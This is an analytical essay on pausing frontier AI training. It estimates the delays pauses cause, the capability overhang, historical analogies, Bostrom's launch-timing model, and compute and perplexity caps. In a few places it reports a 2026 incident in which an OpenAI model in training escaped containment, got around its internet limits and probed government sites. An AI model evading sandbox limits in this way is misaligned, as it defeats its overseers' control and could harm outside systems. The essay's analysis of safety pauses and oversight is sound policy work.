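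Methods probably also improved more slowly than usual that summer. OpenAI acknowledged "delays to frontier research", and right after the incident it stopped research runs in which its best models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

The new safeguards could eventually cause more delay than the pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models. Running the model is a large part of reinforcement learning, because the model has to attempt many tasks. If it were all of the computation, a three-month training run on the same chips would take 18 days longer. The actual delay is shorter, but unlike a two-week pause, it recurs with every run.

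The September pause covered more of OpenAI's work. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company decided to pause on Friday 25 September, five days after the incident. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The pause therefore lasted about six days from the announcement, or 11 if OpenAI stopped training on the day of the incident. The company expects to "hit pause" again.

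OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that caused the September incident. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company planned a new run with additional work on alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. Restarting was probably slower than resuming. Even after an 11-day pause, restarting a three-month run saves time only if the run was less than about six days old. OpenAI's main reason for restarting was that it no longer wanted to continue with that model, which the time formula doesn't account for.

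### Did the pauses delay releases?

The summer pause delayed Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, quotes a spokesperson who said that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks because everything was paused", and that the company then took extra time on safety. OpenAI's own posts describe a halt to certain training, so "everything" is an exaggeration. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, at first only to a limited group of customers.

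A delay of a few weeks fits the formula reasonably well. The pause interrupted training that was already under way, so we would expect it to delay the model by about two weeks, and the extra testing would account for the rest. But OpenAI hasn't published separate figures for the pause and the testing, and a spokesperson's "certain number of weeks" is too vague to test the formula.

By the time of the September pause, Astra was already on sale, so any delay would have affected later models.

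### The six-month pause proposed in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including many AI researchers.

A six-month pause that began just as a developer was about to start a three-month run, about as long as GPT-4's, would have delayed the model by 4.5 months at a rate of 1.40. But critics objected that developers needed more than six months to prepare for their next large runs anyway, so the pause would have fallen between runs and not delayed the next model.

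The delay formula can allow for this by counting only the part of the pause that comes after the planned start date. If the developer had planned to start its three-month run four months into the pause, only the last two months would delay the start. Better methods would make up for some of that delay, so the model would be 1.4 months late. If the developer had planned to start seven months after the pause began, the model would arrive on time.

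The objection was probably right about OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. The objection was weaker for Google, which said in May that its next large model, Gemini, was still in training. A six-month pause would probably have interrupted that run and delayed Gemini by the full six months, unless Google chose to restart the run from scratch.

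The objection also depends on developers being able to keep preparing during the pause. The pause proposed in the letter covered only the training of the most powerful systems, so developers could still have cleaned data, run small experiments and built data centres. A pause that also stopped those activities would have delayed even a run planned for the following year.

The same argument would be much harder to make today. OpenAI and Anthropic together release a new model every 51 days on average, so a six-month pause would span three or four releases. If the pause also covered further reinforcement learning on existing models, it would almost certainly interrupt training in progress.

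### What a developer loses by pausing alone

When one developer pauses and its rivals don't, its lead shrinks by however long the pause delays its next model. Suppose the developer is four months ahead, about the average gap between the best closed and open models in early 2026, and it pauses for three months.

| When the pause comes | Research during the pause | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before an 8.6-month run | continues | 3.5 months |
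| Before a 3-month run | continues | 1.9 months |
| Before a 3-month run | stops, but chips improve | 1.2 months |
| Halfway through a 3-month run | continues | 1 month |

In the second row, the developer's next model is 2.1 months late. Effective compute at the frontier grows about 15-fold a year, or 1.6-fold in 2.1 months. The developer would therefore need 1.6 times the effective compute it had planned to be as far ahead as it would have been without the delay.

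A developer with a four-month lead could delay the start of a three-month training run by about 5.4 months before losing that lead if research continued during the pause, or by about 4.3 months if only chips improved. If the pause interrupted the run instead, the lead would be gone after four months. These figures assume that rivals keep to their usual pace.

If both sides progress at the same rate once training resumes, the lead stays at its new, smaller size. But if leads compound, the permanent reduction could be larger than the table shows.

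Anthropic's change of policy shows how much developers worry about pausing for safety work while others carry on. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Anthropic's explanation concerned the case where one developer pauses and others don't.

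Six months later, OpenAI did pause alone. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Anthropic did not join. It argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI did not visibly lose its position because of the summer pause. When Astra came out, the company said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). This is OpenAI's own comparison, and without the pause it might have been able to make the same claim a few weeks earlier. Still, a developer can probably pause for two weeks without losing its position, even with close rivals. Pausing alone for six months would be a much greater sacrifice.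 If training runs take three months, such a pause would use up a four-month lead even if research continued throughout.

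## Does a pause store up a sudden jump in capability?

One of the main arguments against pausing is that it creates an overhang. Chips and methods may keep improving during a pause, so developers could train a much better model almost as soon as it ends.

The size of an overhang is the effective compute of the largest training run a developer could start tomorrow, divided by the effective compute behind its best existing model. Developers nearly always have some overhang. For example, 100,000 chips could do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, while most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26. The overhang from a pause is only the increase that builds up while training is on hold. That increase causes a sudden jump in capability only if developers can use it quickly, because the pause ends suddenly or because someone breaks it.

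### What builds up during a pause

Chips are the most obvious input that can accumulate during a pause, since a developer can keep buying them and newer ones do more per dollar. Algorithmic improvements also accumulate if research continues, even if a rule forbids using them in large runs.

Developers can store up training data too. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios, includes an option to make companies spend all their compute on serving customers. The group warns that engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run and that companies could still prepare data for later use. It would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

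A pause could leave a company with more or fewer resources for its next training run. If it keeps selling its old model, it earns money for a bigger run later, but investors may lose interest and researchers may leave. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, by the research group AI Impacts, suggests that investors could return quickly after a ban, while skilled people would take longer. These losses matter more for a ban of several years than for a short pause, and more for start-ups than for companies with billions in revenue.

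Experience with large runs doesn't accumulate at all, because nobody is doing them.

### A one-year example

Suppose a developer does no large training runs for a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth is steady, the total stock grows at the same rate, so a developer that keeps its share ends the year with about 2.5 times the computing power it started with. If algorithms also become three times as efficient over the year, the developer's first run after the pause could use about 7.5 times the effective compute of its last run before the pause.

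Without the pause, effective compute at the frontier would have grown about 15-fold, as it normally does in a year. The 7.5-fold jump is therefore worth about nine months of normal progress. If progress then continues at its old rate, the pause causes a lasting delay of about three months.

| What stops for a year | Chips | Methods | Possible jump in effective compute | Normal progress it replaces | Lasting delay |
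|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large runs | × 2.5 | × 3 | 7.5-fold | 8.9 months | 3.1 months |
| Large runs and algorithm research | × 2.5 | × 1 | 2.5-fold | 4.1 months | 7.9 months |
| Large runs, algorithm research and chip production | × 1 | × 1 | none | none | 12 months or more |

If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the jump in the first row is 15-fold and the lasting delay falls to about two and a half months. A developer could remove the delay by using twice its usual share of chips for the first run or training for twice as long. It might be able to rent the extra chips, since the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*.

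Better methods contribute more than extra chips to the jump in the first row, even though people often call this problem a "hardware overhang". The essay *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall AI progress. A pause that doesn't restrict algorithm research therefore leaves the larger source of the overhang in place.

Developers could use part of that overhang during the pause. If the rule bans only runs larger than any before, they can apply the new methods in runs of the old size. The effective compute of their models then grows threefold during the year, and the jump at the end is only 2.5-fold.

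The last row has no jump because nothing is ready to use. Chip designers might still have better designs, but factories would need time to make the chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and very large data centres usually take several years to build. Restarting an existing production line should be quicker, but the expansion missed during the pause would still have to happen afterwards.

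Short pauses create very little overhang. At the rates in the first row, OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer of 2026 would have created an overhang of about 8%, too small to notice in one model.

After a year-long pause, though, the jump could be obvious. OpenAI and Anthropic together would normally spread nine months of progress over about five releases, but after the pause it could all arrive in one. Developers might still take smaller steps, because a run several times larger than any they have done before is more likely to go wrong.

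### Catching up or carrying on

Two simple models give the extremes of what could happen after a pause. In the catch-up model, the capability developers could reach keeps rising while they wait, and they catch up to it once the pause ends. In the resume model, they continue at the old rate from where they stopped, so a one-year pause leaves them permanently a year behind.

Six months after a one-year pause ends, frontier models would have about 58 times their pre-pause effective compute in the catch-up model, but only about four times in the resume model. The pauses in the table range from the first, which is close to the catch-up model, to the last, which is at least as slow as the resume model.

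Which model is closer to the truth depends on where progress comes from. Outside improvements, such as cheaper chips, continue during a pause and help developers catch up. But progress that comes from training and selling large models stops, and developers lose the experience, revenue and research help those models would have brought.

Developers may also catch up gradually. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress.

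If a company stops capability research for the first 12 months, it resumes with four times the compute and moves twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without the pause. By Gan's formula, it then needs about 11 months instead of 18, and finishes about five months late. Capability doesn't jump suddenly in this model because the company still has to do the research, even though the extra chips speed it up.

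### How much do better methods depend on more chips?

The first row of the table assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year while large runs are paused. This assumption is reasonable if experiments continue and new chips keep arriving, but Whitfill and colleagues give a reason to expect slower progress if the supply of chips stops growing.

In their model, compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress, and new ideas get harder to find, so steady progress takes ever more compute. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that AI agents complete half the time. If research compute grows half as fast, the growth rate of the time horizon eventually halves too. If the model includes researchers as a second input, and their number keeps growing as before, the growth rate still falls by about 45%.

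A pause on large runs alone would barely change algorithmic progress in this model. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training takes a tenth of research compute. Moving that tenth to experiments would increase experimental compute by only 11%.

Stopping chip production while research continues has a larger effect. Suppose doubling the compute for experiments doubles the pace of discovery, and ideas get harder to find at the rate the paper uses for OpenAI. If experimental compute stops growing, algorithms improve about 2.1-fold in the first year and 1.5-fold in the second, instead of threefold each year. Pausing chip production therefore reduces the overhang in methods as well as in hardware.

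The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizons rose with training compute in roughly the way the model requires, but the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers don't consider the result decisive.

In the model, AI also cannot speed up research without more compute. METR later found that progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which makes that assumption harder to accept. The finding doesn't refute the model, because compute for experiments may have grown faster.

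*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* takes a different approach but reaches a compatible conclusion, suggesting that only very tight caps on compute would dramatically slow algorithmic progress.

Some people expect limits on compute to speed up algorithmic progress instead. Researchers who can't get more chips might look harder for efficient methods, and some of those methods would work even better at larger scale once the limits ended. This would make the overhang larger. But developers already have strong reasons to look for efficient methods, and Kaplan's statement that algorithms drove most recent progress suggests that developers weren't neglecting algorithms in 2026.

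### Would a jump undo the benefits of a pause?

The strongest argument from overhang against pausing has five premises:

1. A pause would stop training but not progress in chips, which have many other uses and are politically harder to restrict.
2. It would probably end quickly, for example because countries outside it were catching up.
3. Developers would then use the stored-up improvements at once, so capability would rise abruptly.
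4. Abrupt progress would leave less time to notice dangerous behavior, find a remedy and test it, and people could no longer rely on a well-tested model to help check one only slightly more capable.
5. Safety researchers couldn't make up for this during the pause, because they would have only the old models to study.

If all five premises hold, a pause could make AI more dangerous even though it delays AI progress. The premise about old models matters because researchers who learned enough from them could use the pause to prepare for the jump.

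In the one-year example without a pause, they would have about nine months with a series of improving models before reaching the 7.5-fold level. With a pause on large runs alone, they would have 12 months with the old models and then reach that level in a single jump. They would learn less with the pause if they learn more than about 1.3 times as much in a month with improving models as in a month with old ones.

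That is easy to believe, so the argument is a serious objection to a pause that stops only large runs. If algorithm research stops too, researchers give up about four months with improving models and get 12 months with old ones. For the pause to do harm, the improving models must then be about three times as useful per month as the old ones, which is a much stronger claim. If chip production also stops, there is no jump and the pause just adds time.

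These figures assume the worst case, in which developers use the whole overhang on the day the pause ends. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an August 2023 essay, questions that assumption. Its author argues that the direct effect of a pause is delay, and that we shouldn't assume a rebound outweighs the delay without working through the details. People who worry about overhangs often expect the last stage before superhuman AI to take only a year or two anyway. A rebound could shorten that stage substantially only if developers used up the overhang within months. The author doubts they could, because better chips, methods and infrastructure take time to put to use.

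Faster progress after a pause can lower the overall risk. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety during it. The company then moves through the more dangerous levels of capability faster, so it spends fewer months at them. The same pause late in the period would raise the risk, because the company would spend the year holding a more dangerous model.

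This result depends on the assumption that moving from one level to the next is equally dangerous at any speed, which people who worry about overhangs would reject. Gan acknowledges that catching up could increase the risk if faster steps are more than proportionally dangerous. The scenario also assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so the 4.7 points are an illustration rather than a forecast.

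### Would chip makers keep investing?

According to the essay against overhang arguments, a pause would also reduce investment in chips, research and infrastructure, and discourage people from entering the field. AI Impacts makes the same point about chips. AI is a major market for GPUs, and the only one for TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips.

A pause on training would remove only part of this demand, because customers would keep using existing models. But companies also buy chips because they expect better models, so a long pause could make them cut their orders.

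Even a sharp slowdown in investment would not prevent an overhang in the first year. If the stock of chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year and chip makers hold production at its current pace, the stock would still be 1.9 times as large a year later, because so much of it was made recently. If they halved production, it would be about 1.5 times as large. These figures ignore chips that wear out.

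Investment matters much more in a long pause. After five years, the stock would be about 98 times as large if production kept growing, but only about 5.6 times as large if it stayed level. Falling demand is therefore a good reason not to extend today's growth through a pause of many years, but a weak one for a pause of 12 months.

### Does the pause have to end suddenly?

A government could avoid a jump by lifting its limits in steps, so that effective compute rises no faster than it did before the pause, as in the resume model. That schedule would be hard to keep while developers have the chips to go faster and a rival may be about to overtake them.

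Agreements between rival countries are the hardest case, because a country that breaks one can use its overhang at once. Gan (2026) considers a country six months behind the leader in *Agreements Have a Clock*. At the start of a pause, that country would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. After both have paused for two years while compute kept growing, it would need only 5.7 months, although the capability gap hasn't changed. The leader therefore has less time to notice a secret restart and respond.

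A longer pause makes the problem worse. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, criticises a proposed deal in which the United States and China would halt software progress from about 2030 but keep building chips. Compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The deal's designers at AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase makes a runaway burst of AI-driven research about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed, a burst that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 or less than a day in 2040.

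Under Gan's assumption that four times the compute doubles the speed, the same burst would take about five weeks in 2033 and nearly four days in 2040. In a comment on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a reader objected that even these calculations leave out waiting time. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, more chips can't produce it on the first day. This makes a one-day burst hard to believe, but progress could still be much faster than normal.

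Forethought thinks the danger from stored-up chips matters little if AI would almost certainly cause a disaster without a deal. It matters much more if progress would otherwise have been gradual and fairly safe, because the chips could then create a new danger.

### What happened to other technologies?

AI Impacts searched for overhangs in the history of other technologies. It used 21 of its own case studies and the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, mostly on the cost and output of a technology. Together these contained several hundred graphs. It looked for steady growth, then a pause, then faster growth back to the earlier trend. A case counted as an overhang only if the pause also had an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and better inputs explained the recovery. It found no good example.

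Long pauses are common. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) describes 11 series with 18 plateaus, which lasted 21 years on average. The group identified the plateaus by eye, without statistical tests. Many had nothing resembling a rebound. For example, the average fuel efficiency of farm tractors stopped improving in 1940 and had not recovered when the data ended in 1970.

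The closest case is the land speed record. The Second World War moved industry to other work, and no one set a new record between 1939 and 1947. Large gains came only in 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record, and progress was extremely rapid for the next two years. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft during the long pause, but private buyers could not easily get them until after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958.

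Even this case fits only partly. The record didn't quite return to its old trend, and progress soon stopped again. The rebound also came 18 years after the war ended, so it followed the arrival of a new engine more closely than the end of the pause. Few people were trying to break the record, and developers of a more important technology might have adopted jet engines sooner.

The amount of data an optical fibre could carry over a given distance grew steadily until 1985, stalled for five years and then rose quickly back to its trend. This is the pattern a pause might produce, but nobody had restricted the technology. Each earlier generation of fibre had mostly needed one major change in design, but the next needed three at once, so it took longer and brought a larger gain.

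Particle accelerators followed a similar pattern. Growth in their record energy slowed for about five years from 1935 and 20 years from 1960, as existing designs reached their limits, then sped up when physicists developed new ones. Both cases show that progress can come in bursts, but they don't show that a ban would cause one.

Prohibition is a better test of a ban, because the United States banned alcohol in 1920 and allowed it again in 1933. Industry improved greatly in those years and other countries kept making alcohol, so American producers could have returned with much cheaper methods. AI Impacts found no comparable cost figures from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that prices fell suddenly, but drinking habits could have changed for many other reasons.

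A pause can end without giving researchers the sudden and complete freedom that a full rebound requires. This happened with recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. The US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt in 1974 because of safety concerns. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, scientists replaced the halt with strict guidelines that still prohibited some experiments. Some guidelines later became looser, but the rules remain stricter than before the halt.

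AI Impacts thinks this is typical, because governments find it easier to add rules than to remove them, and the people who won a temporary ban will usually fight to extend it. It cites a study of close state referendums in which about 40% of the policies were still in force a century later. This persistence makes a sudden jump less likely, but it also means that a pause meant to be temporary may last longer than intended.

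Nobody has lifted the regulations on nuclear power, so it is evidence only about what people expect would happen if they were lifted. In the United States, reactors were getting cheaper to build in the 1960s, before stricter safety rules helped reverse the trend. Supporters of looser rules say they could cut costs tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. They don't expect the millionfold drop that the old trend would have produced by now. That is hardly surprising, because AI Impacts fitted the trend to only four years of data, from 1963 to 1966.

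The naval treaties between the world wars are another possible case. From 1922 to 1936 they limited the construction of large warships while aircraft kept improving, and the US Navy later grew very quickly around aircraft carriers. But the United States was by then at war with Japan and would have built many ships anyway. The available records of fleet size aren't accurate enough to separate the effect of the treaties from that of the war.

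### Is AI different?

A reader of AI Impacts' search objected that most technologies advance mainly through research on the technology itself, so a pause stops most of their progress. AI progress may depend more on compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers train large models.

The land speed record supports this objection. Racing cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so engines kept improving while the record went unbroken. The only partial rebound found in the search therefore came from a technology whose main input improved independently of it.

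The factoring records of 2026 are an example closer to AI. The 2020 record stood while GPUs and AI agents improved for other reasons, even though nobody had banned factoring large numbers. Within weeks of first breaking it, people had factored a number that needed nearly seven times as much work. A sudden jump can therefore build up in a computing problem when few people are using the available machines to work on it.

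AI research is more closely tied to its inputs than either of these. Developers pay for many of the chips, and their staff discover many of the methods. A pause on large runs alone would leave most of that spending and research in place, so the historical cases give little reason to expect a slow recovery afterwards. They are a better guide to a long ban that also drives away investors and researchers.

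## When should a pause come, and what should it limit?

A developer that waits risks losing customers. If a whole society waits for very powerful AI, people go on dying of diseases that the AI might have cured, but the AI may be less likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs those deaths against the possible reduction in risk. He defines superintelligence only loosely, but the term broadly means AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental work.

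His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, people can expect (1 - x) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 whenever x is below 97%.

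The 97% cut-off depends almost entirely on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life also became twice as good.

Bostrom compares the choice to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because a patient who refuses the operation will still die, only later. The patient can also wait for the surgeon to improve, and Bostrom's second model adds this option.

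### How long is it worth waiting for safer AI?

In this model, each year of safety research makes a launch less dangerous, but people keep dying at the ordinary rate in the meantime. Write m₀ for the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40), m₁ for the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and s for the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If s is constant and people value future years as much as present ones, they should launch once the risk of catastrophe has fallen to:

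(m₀ - m₁) / (m₀ + s)

If a launch today would be 50% likely to end in catastrophe, and that risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year cuts the risk by five percentage points. Each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, but half of those who die would have died in the launch anyway, so the loss from waiting is only about 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly better. After 9.4 years, the risk has fallen to about 19%, and another year would cut it by less than two points. That no longer outweighs the loss from waiting, which has grown to about two points because most of those who die in that year would have survived the launch.

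The next table applies the formula to other cases.

| Risk if launched today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 5% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | launch now | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | launch now | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

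The optimal wait is longest when the rate of safety progress is moderate. When progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and when it is very slow, waiting achieves little.

Caring less about the distant future lengthens the wait, because centuries of extra life then count for less. A 3% yearly discount rate raises the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. But if life after a successful launch is also twice as good, discounting shortens the wait instead, and at the same 3% rate it is 6.7 years.

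### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research will probably advance faster at some stages than at others. Bostrom expects moderate progress until developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because until then researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once the system exists, researchers can test it directly and use it in their work. He therefore expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about a year, and then a slowdown.

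Suppose such a system carries a 20% risk when it first becomes available. Researchers halve the risk in three months, halve it again over the following year, and then reduce it by only 5% a year. By the formula, it is worth waiting through both faster periods and launching after 15 months, when the risk is 5%.

In the same example, reaching that point a year sooner would be worthwhile. If safety progress before then is also 5% a year, skipping a year of it raises the final risk only from 5% to about 5.3%, while each person avoids a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. Bostrom's phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" reflects this reasoning, meaning that the system should be developed quickly, with a pause before it is used widely.

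He also replaces the fixed launch date with a series of safety tests. A system with a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe fails 95% of the tests, while one with a 20% chance fails only 20%. The tests therefore catch very dangerous systems but are poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still improve the average outcome if whoever controls the system is willing to delay when it fails.

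### Objections to Bostrom's timing

Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. Someone who also cares about future generations would worry much less about a delay, since ordinary deaths don't end humanity. If the only other danger were a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from an unrelated cause, the 9.4-year wait would become about 38 years. Bostrom accepts this and cites his 2003 work, which found that even very long delays could be worthwhile on that view. He leaves a full treatment to a later paper. His conclusion should therefore carry little weight with anyone who thinks the main harm of extinction is the loss of future generations.

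Even for people alive today, 1,400 years of life may not be worth 35 times as much as 40 years. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom allows for this with a curvature of 0.26, a value taken from health economics, which lowers the cut-off only from 97% to about 93%. A curvature of 0.8, which represents a much stronger preference for the years people already expect to have, would lower it to about 51%.

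Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years with about the same risk of dying as they now face in less than ten. He thinks such progress is more likely if superintelligence is decades away.

The pause before launch is the weakest part of the plan, because it assumes that developers can hold a dangerous system safely. In Gan's scenario it is better to pause early, because a company runs a risk every month it holds a dangerous model. Bostrom considers a world that becomes more dangerous once the system exists, and finds that doubling the death rate shortens the best pause only slightly. That is a fair reply if the added danger is small. But the OpenAI model that got around its internet limits in September was still in development, so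 the danger may begin well before launch.

A developer also needs enough time to pause, and fifteen months is about twice the average gap between American and Chinese models since 2023. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and would resume it, slowly, only if negotiations failed.

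The mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that developers will know when they are close to the dangerous point. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop. He was writing about Anthropic's plans, but the comparison also applies to Bostrom's, since a developer that rushes ahead and then pauses has to recognise when to pause.

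### A fixed compute cap loosens every year

Anyone who wants to hold AI capability at a particular level has to limit something measurable. The most common proposal is a compute cap, which limits the compute used in one training run. But better methods get more out of the same compute. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the cap must fall by two-thirds each year to keep capability constant.

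The table starts with a cap of 10^26 FLOP. The last column gives the number of H100-class chips that could do the permitted run in three months.

| Years since the cap began | Cap needed, threefold progress | Cap needed, sixfold progress | Chips, threefold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3,500 |
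| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 130 |

Inspectors can find a site with 32,000 chips fairly easily, but they would have far more trouble finding every group of 130 chips. The problem is worse if the aim is to stop others from copying an existing model, because the compute needed to match an old model falls faster than the compute needed to build a better one.

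A fixed cap can still slow progress. Effective compute at the frontier normally grows about 15-fold a year. Under a cap that developers have already reached, it would grow only threefold, through better methods, which is about 40% of the usual pace on a logarithmic scale. A fixed cap therefore loosens in effect over time, at a rate that depends on researchers rather than on the regulator. If the regulator lowers the cap to a third of its level each year to offset this, but methods are really improving ninefold, effective compute still grows threefold.

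A cap of 10^26 FLOP would not have stopped most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Thresholds that trigger safety duties instead of a ban have the same problem. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so many of the most capable models may now fall below the line. Outsiders also overestimated Anthropic's compute, so a regulator would need the developers' own figures to set a better threshold.

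### Could a cap slow the research as well?

Lowering the cap each year would be less urgent if limits on compute also slowed the discovery of better methods. Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (July 2025). He listed 36 pretraining improvements used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each took to develop.

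Most of the 36 improvements needed very little compute by today's standards. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, so a run of 10^26 FLOP uses 2.5 million times as much. Nine of the improvements used almost no compute, although some of those needed many chips for a short time. Barnett found that researchers could still have made about half of the improvements if they had been limited to either the compute used for GPT-2, a 2019 model, or eight H100 chips.

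He therefore doubts that US export controls on chips will do much to slow the discovery of better methods in rival countries. But the improvements that needed more compute may also have been the most valuable, so half of the improvements may not account for half of the progress. If the cap did halve the growth rate of efficiency, methods would improve 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold, and regulators would have to lower the cap by about 42% a year instead of 67%.

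Barnett's method may understate the effect of a cap because he counted only experiments in published papers, leaving out failed attempts and the larger tests that often follow. But it may also overstate the effect, because researchers short of compute would probably use it more carefully. He also left out reinforcement learning and the private work of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Some improvements need a significant amount of compute, and the amount they need has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical improvement of this kind will need 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might slow research noticeably.

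### Limiting pretraining loss

A limit on what a model can do would not loosen as methods improved, as a limit on training compute would. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing the common limits described earlier partly on perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. A model that reaches the limit through a better method counts the same as one that reaches it with more chips.

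Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) sets them out.

First, loss doesn't reflect progress from reinforcement learning. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have restricted little throughout the period when reasoning models appeared.

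Developers could also cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick but might struggle with subtler ones, and some changes that raise the loss could be honest improvements.

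Kaplan's remaining worry is that companies would move their effort into reinforcement learning, where he thinks the risk of unintended behavior is greater. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

By a rough calculation, the shift could be large. If a developer's compute grows fivefold in a year and pretraining becomes three times as efficient, reaching the same loss takes one-fifteenth of the previous share of compute. A developer that had split its training compute equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning could then use about 97% of it for reinforcement learning, which is almost ten times the amount of compute it used for that stage the year before.

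It is also hard to choose where to set the limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A limit 0.05 below the current best loss would take more than two years to reach at the old rate, but less than four months at the new one.

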